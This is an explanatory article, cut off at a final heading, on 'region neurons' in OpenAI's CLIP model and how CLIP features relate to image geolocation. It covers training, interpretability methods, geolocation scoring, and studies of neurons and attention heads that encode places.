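# Geographic Region Neurons in CLIP and Image Geolocation

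## What is CLIP, and how is photo geolocation measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that matches pictures with text, released by OpenAI in 2021. Researchers found units inside it, called region neurons, that each respond mainly to one part of the world, whether it appears as a landscape, a flag, a map or a written place name. CLIP has also become a common starting point for image geolocation, the task of estimating where a photo was taken from what it shows, and companies now sell geolocation tools to police. The idea that region neurons power surveillance combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that CLIP has region neurons, that CLIP's features help to locate photos, and that the commercial products depend on those neurons or features.

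### How CLIP learns and classifies

Most image classifiers before CLIP learned from a fixed list of labels, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used captions instead. They collected 400 million pairs of images and text from public sources on the internet, searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. The core of the query list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and the team added the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles. The list almost certainly includes the names of countries and large cities, so CLIP was trained on many captions that name places, although the team gave it no coordinates to predict.

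CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Such a vector is an embedding. To compare an image embedding u with a text embedding v, CLIP uses their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on their lengths.

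Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the model computes the similarity of every image with every text, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training pushes the similarity of the real pairs up and that of all the others down. For image i, the quantity to minimise is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s · cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)) ]

where s is a scale factor that the model learns along with its other weights. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images, and the loss is the average of the two. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the network predict each caption word for word, and gave that up because it learned too slowly. The matching task is easier, and it rewards any clue that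 separates the right caption from 32,767 wrong ones. If the caption mentions Lisbon, tiled façades and yellow trams are such clues.

After training, CLIP can sort images into categories for which it never had labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort photos by country, a user writes one sentence per country, such as "a photo taken in Peru". The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, the image encoder does the same with the photo, and CLIP picks the country whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the photo. Scaling the similarities and normalising them, as in training, gives a probability for each country. This step magnifies small gaps. Suppose the only candidates are Peru, with a similarity of 0.25, and Bolivia, with 0.22. At a scale of 100, the maximum that CLIP's developers allowed, the probabilities are about 95% and 5%.

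The wording of the sentences also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, writing "A photo of a" before the label raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different wordings added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

Unlike zero-shot classification, a linear probe needs labelled examples. The researcher freezes CLIP, runs the labelled images through its image encoder, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting features. Radford and colleagues preferred this to retraining the whole network, because retraining can repair weak features and so hide the weakness. Zero-shot classification also uses a linear classifier, but the text encoder supplies the weights that a probe learns from examples. On most of their datasets,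 zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 points below the probe. A successful probe shows that CLIP's features contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. It doesn't show whether any single neuron carries that information, because the classifier can combine hundreds of neurons.

### What counts as a neuron, and how to study one

Five of the original CLIP models use a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, as their image encoder. Each layer of a ResNet slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), the main study of CLIP's units, treats each channel in the last convolutional layer as one neuron. It focuses on RN50x4, a mid-sized model with 2,560 such neurons.

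After that layer, an attention step reduces each map to a single number by taking a weighted average over positions, and a linear projection turns the results into an embedding of 640 numbers. The neurons therefore come just before the embedding, and each number in the embedding combines many neurons. Goh and colleagues write that if position and vector lengths are ignored, the match score between an image and a text reduces to xᵀWy, where x holds the neurons' activations, W is a fixed matrix and y is the text embedding. For a given text, Wy is a list of weights, one per neuron, showing which neurons raise the score and which lower it.

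The other CLIP models use a vision transformer, which has no such final layer of channels. It cuts the image into square patches (14 by 14 pixels in the largest version, ViT-L/14), turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which attention heads move information between patches. A "neuron" there has to mean something else, such as one hidden unit inside a layer, so Goh and colleagues' findings, which come from ResNets, may not carry over. This matters for geolocation because *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known CLIP-based geolocation systems, is built on ViT-L/14.

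Researchers have three basic ways to find out what a neuron responds to. The simplest is to run a large collection of images through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If they all show Australia, that strongly suggests the neuron responds to Australia. But images that activate the neuron less strongly can show different things. Goh and colleagues therefore also sampled images from the whole range of activations, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and had a person sort them into categories without seeing the activations.

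Another way is to synthesise an image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes this as generating examples of what a network, or a part of it, responds to. The procedure starts from an arbitrary input, computes how a small change in each pixel would change the neuron's activation, alters the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The result does not depend on which photos are in a collection. The procedure works badly for neurons that respond to several distinct kinds of image, because it tends either to blend them into nonsense or to show only one. Goh and colleagues got round this by steering the synthesis towards a chosen theme, such as faces or architecture, using a linear probe trained to recognise that theme. OpenAI's announcement accompanying the study, *multimodal neurons*, points to OpenAI Microscope, a public catalogue of synthesised images and top-activating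 examples for every neuron in RN50x4.

The last method works only on models that can read text in images. The researcher renders words as pictures, feeds them to the image encoder rather than the text encoder, and ranks the words by how strongly they activate the neuron. When photos of a place and a picture of its name activate the same neuron, visual resemblance cannot be the reason. Similar spellings can mislead, however. One neuron in the study responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. None of the three methods measures what a neuron contributes to the model's output. That requires an ablation, in which the researcher silences the neuron and sees what changes.

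### How to score a guess

A geolocation system takes a photo without its location metadata and returns a latitude and a longitude. The error is the great-circle distance between the guess and the true place, the shortest path over the Earth's surface. The usual formula is the haversine:

d = 2r · arcsin √[ sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ]

Here φ stands for latitude, λ for longitude, and r for the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km.

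Researchers summarise the errors over a test set in two main ways. One is the median error: half the guesses are closer than this and half are further off. The mean is less informative, because a few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate it. On 5,000 Street View locations, PIGEON's median error was 44.35 km and its mean error 251.6 km. The other summary is accuracy within a radius, the share of guesses that fall within a set distance of the true place. There are five standard radii, each with a nickname:

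| Radius | Nickname |
|---|---|
| 1 km | street |
| 25 km | city |
| 200 km | region |
| 750 km | country |
| 2,500 km | continent |

The nicknames are only approximate. Someone who guesses Paris for a photo of Lyon is about 390 km off, which counts as a hit at "country" level and a miss at "region" level. A guess in the wrong country can also count as a "country" hit. In the same Street View test, PIGEON's guess was in the right country for 91.96% of locations and within 750 km for 94.52%.

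Four test sets recur in the literature.

- IM2GPS has 237 Flickr photos, so a single photo is worth 0.4 percentage points.
- IM2GPS3k is a larger set of the same kind, with about 3,000 photos.
- YFCC4k has about 4,000 photos from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr images and videos.
- GWS15k has about 15,000 Google Street View images, many of them from places that tourists rarely photograph.

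The kinds of photos in these sets matter as much as their number. Hays and Efros, who built IM2GPS, report in *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization* (2015) that they drew 400 photos at random and removed unsuitable ones, such as abstract or badly blurred shots. Only about 5% of the remaining 237 show a recognisable tourist site, which does not fit Haas and colleagues' description of IM2GPS as a landmark-only set.

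Overlap with training data is a more serious worry. Haas and colleagues measured the share of test locations that lie more than 100 metres from every photo in a training collection that many systems share. The share is 92% for GWS15k but only 23% to 42% for the three Flickr sets above and a fourth, YFCC26k, so most of the photos in those four sets were taken within 100 metres of a training photo. CLIP may also have trained on some of the YFCC4k test photos, because roughly 15 million of its 400 million training pairs come from YFCC100M.

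Some results come instead as points in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Street View scene and mark their guess on a map. Haas and colleagues worked out the scoring rule for the world map by recording results from the game. It is approximately

score = 5000 · exp(−error in km / 1492.7)

An error of 44 km gives 5000 · exp(−0.0295), or about 4,850 points, and an error of 750 km gives 5000 · exp(−0.502), or about 3,025. A guess 1 km away gets about 4,997 points, and one 25 km away still gets about 4,917. A high GeoGuessr score is therefore good evidence that a system finds the right part of a country, but almost no evidence that it can find the right street.

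### Geolocation before CLIP

*IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) was the first attempt to place ordinary photos anywhere on Earth with the help of internet images. It compared a photo with about 6.5 million Flickr images by simple properties such as colour, texture and the directions of straight lines, and took the coordinates of the closest match as the answer. It placed 16% of the test photos within 200 km. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) turned the problem into classification. It divided the map into ever smaller cells until none held more than 10,000 training photos, dropped the cells with fewer than 50, and trained a convolutional network on 91 million photos to pick among the 26,263 that remained. These cells, which later papers call geocells, are small in cities and large in the countryside. Because the network outputs a probability for every cell, it can split the probability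 for a picture of a fjord between Norway and New Zealand, where a system that predicts coordinates directly would have to name one point. PlaNet placed 53.6% of the IM2GPS test photos within 750 km, against 35.4% for an improved version of IM2GPS, though PlaNet had 14 times as much training data. Weyand and colleagues also compared it with ten well-travelled people at GeoGuessr. PlaNet won 28 of the 50 rounds, with a median error of 1,132 km to the humans' 2,321 km, and neither side placed any scene within city range.

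## What do region neurons respond to, and how were they found?

CLIP's image encoder developed neurons that respond to places, even though its training pairs didn't include the coordinates that PlaNet learned from. Most of the evidence on these neurons comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which studied the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models.

### How the team found them

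The search began when Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh of OpenAI looked through the images that most strongly activate single neurons in CLIP. They found a neuron that responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders and a picture of the word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had described similar cells in the human brain that respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues called both kinds of cell multimodal neurons and began to sort CLIP's neurons into families by subject, including people, emotions, religions, brands, holidays and regions of the world.

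Researchers sorted the neurons by hand, using synthesised images, the photos that activated each neuron most, and rendered words. In a check of 50 neurons, 38 had a single recognisable meaning, 9 responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and 3 could not be interpreted. Because the sample is small, the true share of neurons with one clear meaning could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

### What activates a region neuron

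A typical region neuron responds to the names of a country and its cities, and to the country's architecture, public figures, distinctive clothing and wildlife. It also responds to the faces of the most common ethnic group there, and to the local script if that is not the Roman alphabet. CLIP recognises Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing, which activates the matching region neurons, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which it responded to the meaning of a word in such a script. A shop sign in Tokyo is therefore recognised as Japanese by how its characters look.

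People associate all of these with a place, but they can appear elsewhere. A poster of Sydney in a Berlin travel agency should also activate the Australia neuron.

Region neurons also respond to world maps. When the researchers showed CLIP a map, even one without labels, a region neuron responded at its own part of the map. They could see where it responded because a neuron in this layer has a separate value for each position in the image. The responses were strongest around distinctive coastlines, such as the Gulf of Carpentaria and the Cape York Peninsula for Australia and the Gulf of Guinea for Africa, so the neurons probably recognise the shape of the coast. A coastline on a map looks nothing like a kangaroo or the word "Sydney", so visual similarity cannot explain why the same neuron responds to all three.

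The map test misses small places. Neurons for New York or for Israel and Palestine may not respond to a world map at all, although other evidence shows what they represent. Image size could be one reason. Radford and colleagues designed RN50x4, the study's main model, to take images of 288 by 288 pixels, and Israel is about one pixel wide on a world map of that width.

Goh and colleagues call many other neurons "secondarily regional" because they have another main subject and respond weakly to one part of the map. A neuron for entrepreneurship responds to California, and a neuron for cold responds to the Arctic. A neuron for angels responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Some of these links are offensive, such as an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America and a neuron that ties terrorism to the Middle East. Because the responses are weak, a single one could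 be an accident, so the researchers recommend checking that the neuron responds to the same region on several different maps and to the written names of countries or cities there. These neurons could still be useful for geolocation, since knowing that a scene looks cold narrows down where it might be.

### From hemispheres to cities

The regions vary widely in size. One neuron covers the whole world. Another covers the Northern Hemisphere and responds to bears, moose, coniferous forest and the entire upper third of a world map. Others cover the United States and, within it, the West Coast.

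Goh and colleagues report that a broad region neuron often does not respond when a narrower one fits. The United States neuron, for example, generally does not respond to a picture of an American city's name, such as "Seattle", while the narrower West Coast neuron does. The Europe neuron, however, does respond to the names of European cities. Goh and colleagues leave open why the broad neurons often fail to respond, but a likely reason is redundancy. CLIP's match score adds up weighted contributions from all the neurons, so the text "United States" can give a positive weight to the West Coast neuron directly, and the broader neuron would add little by responding as well. Someone who used only the United States neuron to find American photos would probably miss many from Los Angeles.

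The places that get a neuron also vary from model to model, apparently in part by chance. Every model in the study has an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom. How often a place occurs in the training data does not seem to explain this fully. The researchers guess that a place forms its own neuron less reliably when it belongs to an obvious larger group. Where the United Kingdom has no neuron, the Europe neuron seems to cover it. Some models have a single neuron for Africa, and others have separate ones, for instance for the east and for the south and west. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has less to merge with and less to split into. This explanation is plausible, but four models are far too few to test it. Testing it properly would require training the same model many times from different random starting points and counting which neurons reappear.

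### How many region neurons there are

Goh and colleagues compiled a list of geographic terms so they could count region neurons without inspecting thousands of neurons. The list included the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the corresponding adjectives and names of inhabitants, and currencies. For each neuron, they checked how many of the five English words that activate it most strongly were on the list. All five were on the list for 64 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5%), and for between 2% and 4% of neurons in the other models.

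This rule is too strict, because many words point to a place without naming it. A Canada neuron may have "hockey" among its top five, a Germany neuron "volkswagen", and a neuron for the tropics "palm". The researchers therefore sorted the neurons into groups by how many of their five words were geographic, estimated what share of each group was really regional, and combined the results. If nₖ is the number of neurons with k geographic words and pₖ is the estimated share of these that are regional, the overall share is

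(n₀p₀ + n₁p₁ + … + n₅p₅) / 2,560

The answer depends on which neurons count as regional. The researchers were unsure whether to include neurons with several meanings, only one of which is a place, or neurons that respond to regions only secondarily.

| Definition | Share of RN50x4's neurons | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All five top words are geographic | 2.5% | 64 |
| Estimate with a fairly conservative definition | about 4% | about 100 |
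| Estimate with a liberal definition | up to 8% | up to about 205 |

A small change in how strictly a person judges the neurons outside the first row can double the estimated share of regional neurons. If all 64 neurons in the first row are regional, the overall share reaches 4% when about 1.5% of the remaining 2,496 are regional, and 8% when just under 6% are.

Another weakness of word lists is that CLIP partly treats words as shapes. Goh and colleagues fed pictures of words to the image encoder, subtracted the average response to many words, and looked at which words were most similar. For "France", the nearest words were "French", "Francis" and "Paris", followed by French function words such as "les" and "des", with the misspelling "Pairs" close behind. A word embedding learned from text alone puts Austria, Belgium and Germany next to France. A neuron's top words may therefore reflect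 spelling or language as well as geography. All five of a neuron's top words are unlikely to be place names by accident, so the classification of the 64 is fairly safe, but it is much less safe for neurons with one or two geographic words.

Researchers outside OpenAI have also found geographic neurons in CLIP. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) studied a smaller CLIP model, RN50. They synthesised three images for each of the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer, compared the channels by how they respond to such images, and drew a map on which similar channels lie close together. The neurons for India, China and Japan were near one another. By inspecting the images, they assigned 14 channels to a cluster for Asia. That cluster is about 0.7% of the layer, which is consistent with a total of a few per cent for the whole world. The study is only a partial check on OpenAI's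 result, because Bykov and colleagues knew that result, copied its settings for synthesising images, and used example photos from OpenAI's public catalogue, so they would probably share any bias in those methods.

### A close look at an Africa neuron

RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. This surprised Goh and colleagues, who had feared that the model would treat the continent as a single block because CLIP's training text was meant to be English only. When they synthesised an image for the South African neuron, it contained the word "Imbewu", which they had to look up and found was the title of a South African television drama. Even so, Africa gets only about 4% of the model's region neurons, although it has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. Several Western countries have their own neurons, and some also have neurons for parts of the country. The researchers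 examined one region neuron in much more detail than the rest.

For the detailed study, the team charted what one neuron responds to at each level of activation. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 400 images blind, with a fixed number from each level. Strong activations are so rare that finding enough images for the most extreme levels can require checking millions.

The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national markers, including internet domain endings, mobile phone companies, television networks and maps. Medium activations, which are far more common, were mostly related to ethnicity and came from images of people of African descent. This was the first neuron the team had studied closely in which medium and strong activations had such different causes.

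Their tentative explanation is about the strength of evidence. Almost any picture of people gives some indication of ethnicity, but that is weak evidence of where the picture was taken. Flags are rare in photos and say much more. The difference is easy to put in numbers. The odds that a photo comes from a region, after one has seen a clue in it, are

odds after = odds before × P(clue | region) / P(clue | elsewhere)

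Suppose one photo in 100 comes from the region. A clue that is five times as common there as elsewhere raises the probability that a photo is from the region to about 5%, and a clue that is 1,000 times as common raises it to about 91%. If the neuron's activation roughly follows the strength of the evidence, faces should produce medium values and flags high ones, which is the pattern in the chart.

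The same pattern limits how useful the neuron is for identifying location. Most photos contain no flag or country name, and on those the neuron responds mainly to what the people look like. A photo of a Black family in Atlanta would probably activate it too.

The study also found that the neuron's value falls below zero in response to the Tesla logo, people of non-African descent, and symbols of other countries, such as the British flag. Many of the lowest values came from military vehicles and handguns. The researchers wonder whether this is because Ghana, the country name to which the neuron responds most, ranks as more peaceful than most African countries. The experiment doesn't test that idea, and it seems far-fetched. Negative values have no direct effect on the rest of the model, because a step called ReLU sets them to zero before the next stage.

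The article's text calls this the East Africa neuron, but the chart's caption describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Ghana is in West Africa, about 4,000 km from Kenya. Either the text or the caption has the wrong name, or the neuron covers much more of the continent than "East Africa" suggests. The finding about flags and faces holds for the neuron in the chart, whichever it is, but it isn't good evidence that CLIP has a well-defined unit for East Africa.

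Goh and colleagues also point out that charts of this kind show precision, the share of images activating the neuron at a given level that belong to a category, but not recall, the share of that category's images that activate the neuron. If 2,000 of a million images show Ghana, and a neuron responds strongly to 100 images, 90 of them of Ghana, its precision is 90% but its recall is only 4.5%. Measuring recall requires starting with examples of the category and recording how the neuron responds to them. The team did this for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, using photos of eleven public figures. For the Africa neurons they used words, colouring a map by how strongly each country's name activated each neuron. They report no such test with photos of African countries.

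### Why captions could produce such neurons

Goh and colleagues think that region neurons are a natural result of training on captions. Much of what people write online depends on where they are or what place they are writing about. Blizzards come up more often in connection with Canada, for example, and Vegemite with Australia. Models trained on text tend to learn such topics, and CLIP's text encoder should too. If the text encoder represents "Canada" and the image encoder has no matching representation, the correct pair gets a lower score. The text encoder could drop the topic, but the region helps to pick out the right caption. The image encoder therefore develops a visual version of the topic. It learns to give a similar signal for a maple-leaf flag, a snowy street in Toronto and the word "Canada" on a jersey, because their captions have topics in common.

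The argument explains why CLIP should contain information about regions, but not why that information should be concentrated in single neurons when it could be spread over hundreds.

The study also examined an early version of CLIP that learned by predicting captions word for word instead of matching them to images, and its features looked similar. This suggests that captions matter more than the particular way of training on them. However, the study did not include a comparison with a model trained without captions.

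A later paper, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), compared vision transformers trained as image classifiers with those trained as CLIP models. Features in the classifiers responded to single objects or common backgrounds, while features in the deeper layers of the CLIP models responded to conceptual categories of objects. An ImageNet classifier only has to tell 1,000 labels apart, so training it does little to encourage broader concepts.

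In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features for individual countries in a transformer version of CLIP. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here of 24,576. They found a Brazil feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the wavy paving of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. A Germany feature responds to the Brandenburg Gate, the national football shirt and Oktoberfest. They then looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. The closest feature responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most were of lamps. They concluded that language gives CLIP a kind of cultural knowledge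 that images alone do not provide.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different collections of images, so captions are not the only difference between them, and the researchers searched by hand and describe only a few countries. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by training a CLIP model and a DINO model (an image-only model of the same kind as DINOv2) with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Only the CLIP model also saw the captions. With linear probes, the two scored almost the same on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP did better on car models (74.7% to 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% to 43.0%).

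Liu and colleagues also selected pairs of images whose similarity was above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to group images by object type or visible text, and DINO by colour and style. When the researchers connected each encoder to a language model, the version with CLIP correctly answered 47.5% of questions about text in images, compared with 40.0% for the version with DINO.

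So captions alone, with the images held constant, push a model towards fine distinctions between kinds of things and towards reading. Both would help form a unit that links a country's name with its buildings. But Liu and colleagues did not test geography. The caption explanation is well supported but will remain unproven until someone tests it directly by searching their two models for country features.

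### Neurons with two places, and places with no neuron

Some neurons respond to more than one place, like the one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call a neuron conjoined when its meanings share a superficial feature, in this case spelling, but otherwise differ. They suggest that the overlap may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, or that it may be an efficient way to fit more concepts into a limited number of neurons. They also say it could be coincidence, since some odd combinations are bound to occur among so many neurons and meanings.

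Consistent with the packing idea, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) later reported that CLIP models encode more distinct concepts than image classifiers trained on fixed labels. The paper attributes this to language supervision and connects it with neurons that have several meanings. If so, training on captions would explain both why CLIP has region neurons and why some of them have several meanings.

A mixed neuron is ambiguous by itself for geolocation. This one responds to both Philadelphia and Manila, which are more than 13,000 km apart. The model can still separate the two cities if it combines this neuron with others, such as one for the United States or one for palm trees.

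CLIP must represent many places through combinations of neurons, because it can recognise many more places than it has region neurons. In the post that accompanied the study, OpenAI staff describe running their personal photos through CLIP and noticing that it could often identify pictures from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and San Francisco did not break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies in a direction, meaning a weighted mix of many neurons, or in some more complicated structure.

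The story is an anecdote without numbers, but it shows that CLIP can recognise at least one city without a dedicated neuron for it. The lack of a neuron for a place therefore does not mean that CLIP cannot recognise that place. For example, the small number of Africa neurons is weak evidence that CLIP cannot tell African countries apart, and Goh and colleagues themselves warn against that inference. Successful geolocation also does not prove that CLIP is using region neurons.

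### Does the model depend on them?

Knowing what activates CLIP's region neurons doesn't show whether CLIP needs them, a question researchers had debated about other networks well before CLIP. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks did not need such neurons, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. On this view, a neuron that responds selectively to one thing may distract researchers trying to understand how the network works.

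*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that a neuron's selectivity was a reasonably good guide to how much accuracy falls when the neuron is silenced. Earlier work had found selectivity a poor guide to the fall in overall accuracy. The two results are compatible because silencing a neuron can ruin accuracy on one class out of 1,000 and hardly move the average. Also, a network that has come to rely on selective neurons may still have been able to learn the task without them. The right test of CLIP's Australia neuron is therefore to silence it and measure accuracy on photos of Australia, since the average over all photos would hide the effect.

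Goh and colleagues report no such test. Their closest experiment was on emotion neurons. They gave the model a blank image, artificially raised a neuron's activation, and confirmed that the match with the corresponding emotion word increased. This shows that a neuron can influence the output, but not how much it contributes when the model processes a real photo. They report no equivalent experiment for region neurons.

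Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, ran the kind of experiment that is missing, on chat models that accept images. They used questions about pictures from 25 cultures, which they defined mostly by country and language, and put all the questions in English so that language skill would not distort the result. On half of the questions they recorded how often each neuron was active for each culture. They then scored each neuron by a simple margin,

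score = P₁ − P₂

where P₁ is the probability that the neuron is active for the culture that activates it most, and P₂ is the same probability for the runner-up. For each culture they switched off the highest-scoring neurons, up to 1% of the total, and tested the model on the other half of the questions.

Switching off the neurons selected for a culture lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about that culture by 5.5 percentage points on average, and on questions about other cultures by 0.6. Switching off a random 1% of neurons lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The result was similar in Pangea-7B (4.3 and 0.7 points), but the effect was much weaker in LLaVA-v1.6 (1.4 and 0.6). So at least two of the three models rely on a small, partly specialised set of neurons for knowledge about particular cultures, although they keep most of their accuracy without it.

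This is indirect evidence that CLIP uses its region neurons. Zhao and colleagues switched off large groups of neurons at once, so we can learn little about any single neuron from the result. They also worked only on the part of each model that produces language, whereas CLIP's region neurons are in an image encoder.

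## Do newer CLIP models keep geography in single neurons?

Goh and colleagues found region neurons in ResNet versions of CLIP, but most CLIP-based geolocation systems use vision transformers. A literature search found no study that repeats the region-neuron tests on a transformer to see whether one neuron responds to a country's scenes, its shape on a map and its written name. Studies using other methods have found geographic information in the transformers' attention heads and in directions that combine many neurons.

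### Neuron, head or direction

In each layer of a transformer, a small network called an MLP follows the attention heads. It processes each patch separately, and researchers call its hidden units the transformer's neurons. ViT-L/14, the version PIGEON uses, has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 neurons. That makes 384 heads and about 98,000 neurons in total, compared with 2,560 neurons in the ResNet layer that Goh and colleagues studied most closely.

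A direction is a weighted mix of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest kind, with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. An attention head can represent more than a single neuron because its output in ViT-L/14 can vary in 64 dimensions, enough to hold separate directions for many countries.

| Unit | Sign that it carries geography | Sign that the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | It responds to photos, maps and the written name of one place, but not to similar places | Silencing it lowers accuracy on that place more than on others |
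| Attention head | Its output changes with a photo's location more than with its subject or style | Removing it lowers accuracy at naming countries more than at naming objects |
| Direction | After fitting on some photos, it predicts the location of others | Shifting the model's activations along it changes the place the model names, and little else |

### How an embedding splits into parts

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked out how much each attention head contributes to the final embedding. They could do this because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. The total that matters is the one at an extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. A linear projection P turns the final total into the embedding, so the embedding is itself a sum:

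embedding = P z₀ + Σₗ P aₗ + Σₗ P mₗ

Here z₀ is the starting value, aₗ is what the attention heads of layer l add, and mₗ is what its MLP adds. A normalisation step complicates the formula slightly. The same method does not work across the layers of a ResNet, where a ReLU follows each addition.

The attention term splits further. Head h gives each patch i a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and transforms the patch's vector zᵢ with a fixed matrix Wₕ. Its contribution to the embedding is

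cₕ = Σᵢ αᵢ P Wₕ zᵢ

This vector has the same length as a text embedding, so researchers can compare the two. If a photo matches the sentence "a photo taken in Portugal", they can calculate how much of the match comes from each head and each part of the picture.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter by mean-ablation, which replaces a part's contribution with its average over many images and so removes any information about the current image. Ablating all the MLPs in ViT-L lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy collapsed when those four were ablated as well. The team therefore concentrated on the 64 heads in the last four layers.

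This ablation removes only a component's direct contribution to the embedding. An MLP can still affect the result by changing the input to later attention heads, so its small direct effect does not mean its total effect is small.

### Heads described by place names

The next step was to find out what each head contributes. The team asked ChatGPT for short image descriptions and ended up with 3,498, ranging from colours and shapes to sentences such as "Picture taken in Cyprus". An algorithm called TEXTSPAN then picked the descriptions that best fit each head:

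1. Run many images through CLIP and record the head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Compare every description with every contribution, using the dot product.
3. Choose the description whose scores vary most from image to image.
4. Subtract that description's direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
5. Repeat, so that each new description captures variation that the earlier ones missed.

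The method describes a head by how its scores differ between photos, so a head that gives every photo the same score for Cyprus will not receive the Cyprus description, even if that score is high.

At least three heads in ViT-L have top five descriptions that all name places. The table also includes two other heads for comparison. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so layer 23 is the last.

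| Head | Top five descriptions, shortened |
|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 1 | Southeastern United States, Netherlands, Brazil, Australian bush, English countryside |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul |
| Layer 22, head 13 | Thailand, Netherlands, southeastern United States, Australian bush, Spain |
| Layer 22, head 2 | Urban park, home interior, subway station, street scene, boating on a lake |
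| Layer 21, head 7 | Pin, thimble, bookmark, Rwanda, pen |

These heads differ from region neurons because each of the first three distinguishes places on several continents, while the Australia neuron responds to one country. Such a head is more like the "location" field on a form than a label that reads "Australia". Two of the heads share three of their five descriptions, so if a researcher removed one, the other might partly replace it.

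Gandelsman and colleagues label layer 22, head 2 "Locations", but it distinguishes kinds of setting rather than parts of the world. Other heads combine a place with unrelated things. Layer 21, head 7, for example, combines Rwanda with sewing equipment. Many heads in layer 20 are also mixed like this, so geographic information is not confined to the three clearest heads.

The descriptions are convenient labels. A head can only receive one that is in the pool, and the team asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had already noticed. The team reports that 60 descriptions per head preserve almost all of the model's accuracy on ImageNet (72.77%, compared with 75.25%). This is limited evidence for the labels, because any 60 independent directions would cover nearly all of the roughly 64 dimensions in which a head can vary. Still, the ChatGPT descriptions did better than random directions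 at every number of descriptions the team tried.

For one photo containing the Eiffel Tower, the description that best matched the output of layer 22, head 13 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to that match. This suggests that the head responds to visible evidence of a place, although a famous landmark is an easy case.

The study used OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP trained on a different collection of images. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied TEXTSPAN to six transformers, three of them from OpenAI. They then had ChatGPT name the property each head's descriptions share. They report a "location" head in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as well, so such heads are not unique to OpenCLIP.

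They also checked by hand how well the names fit. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 45% of the heads had at least three descriptions that matched their name, compared with 56% in the OpenCLIP version and 15% to 44% in the smaller models. The name is therefore only a rough guide for a typical head, and a head named "location" needs checking against its descriptions.

### What happened when researchers removed location heads

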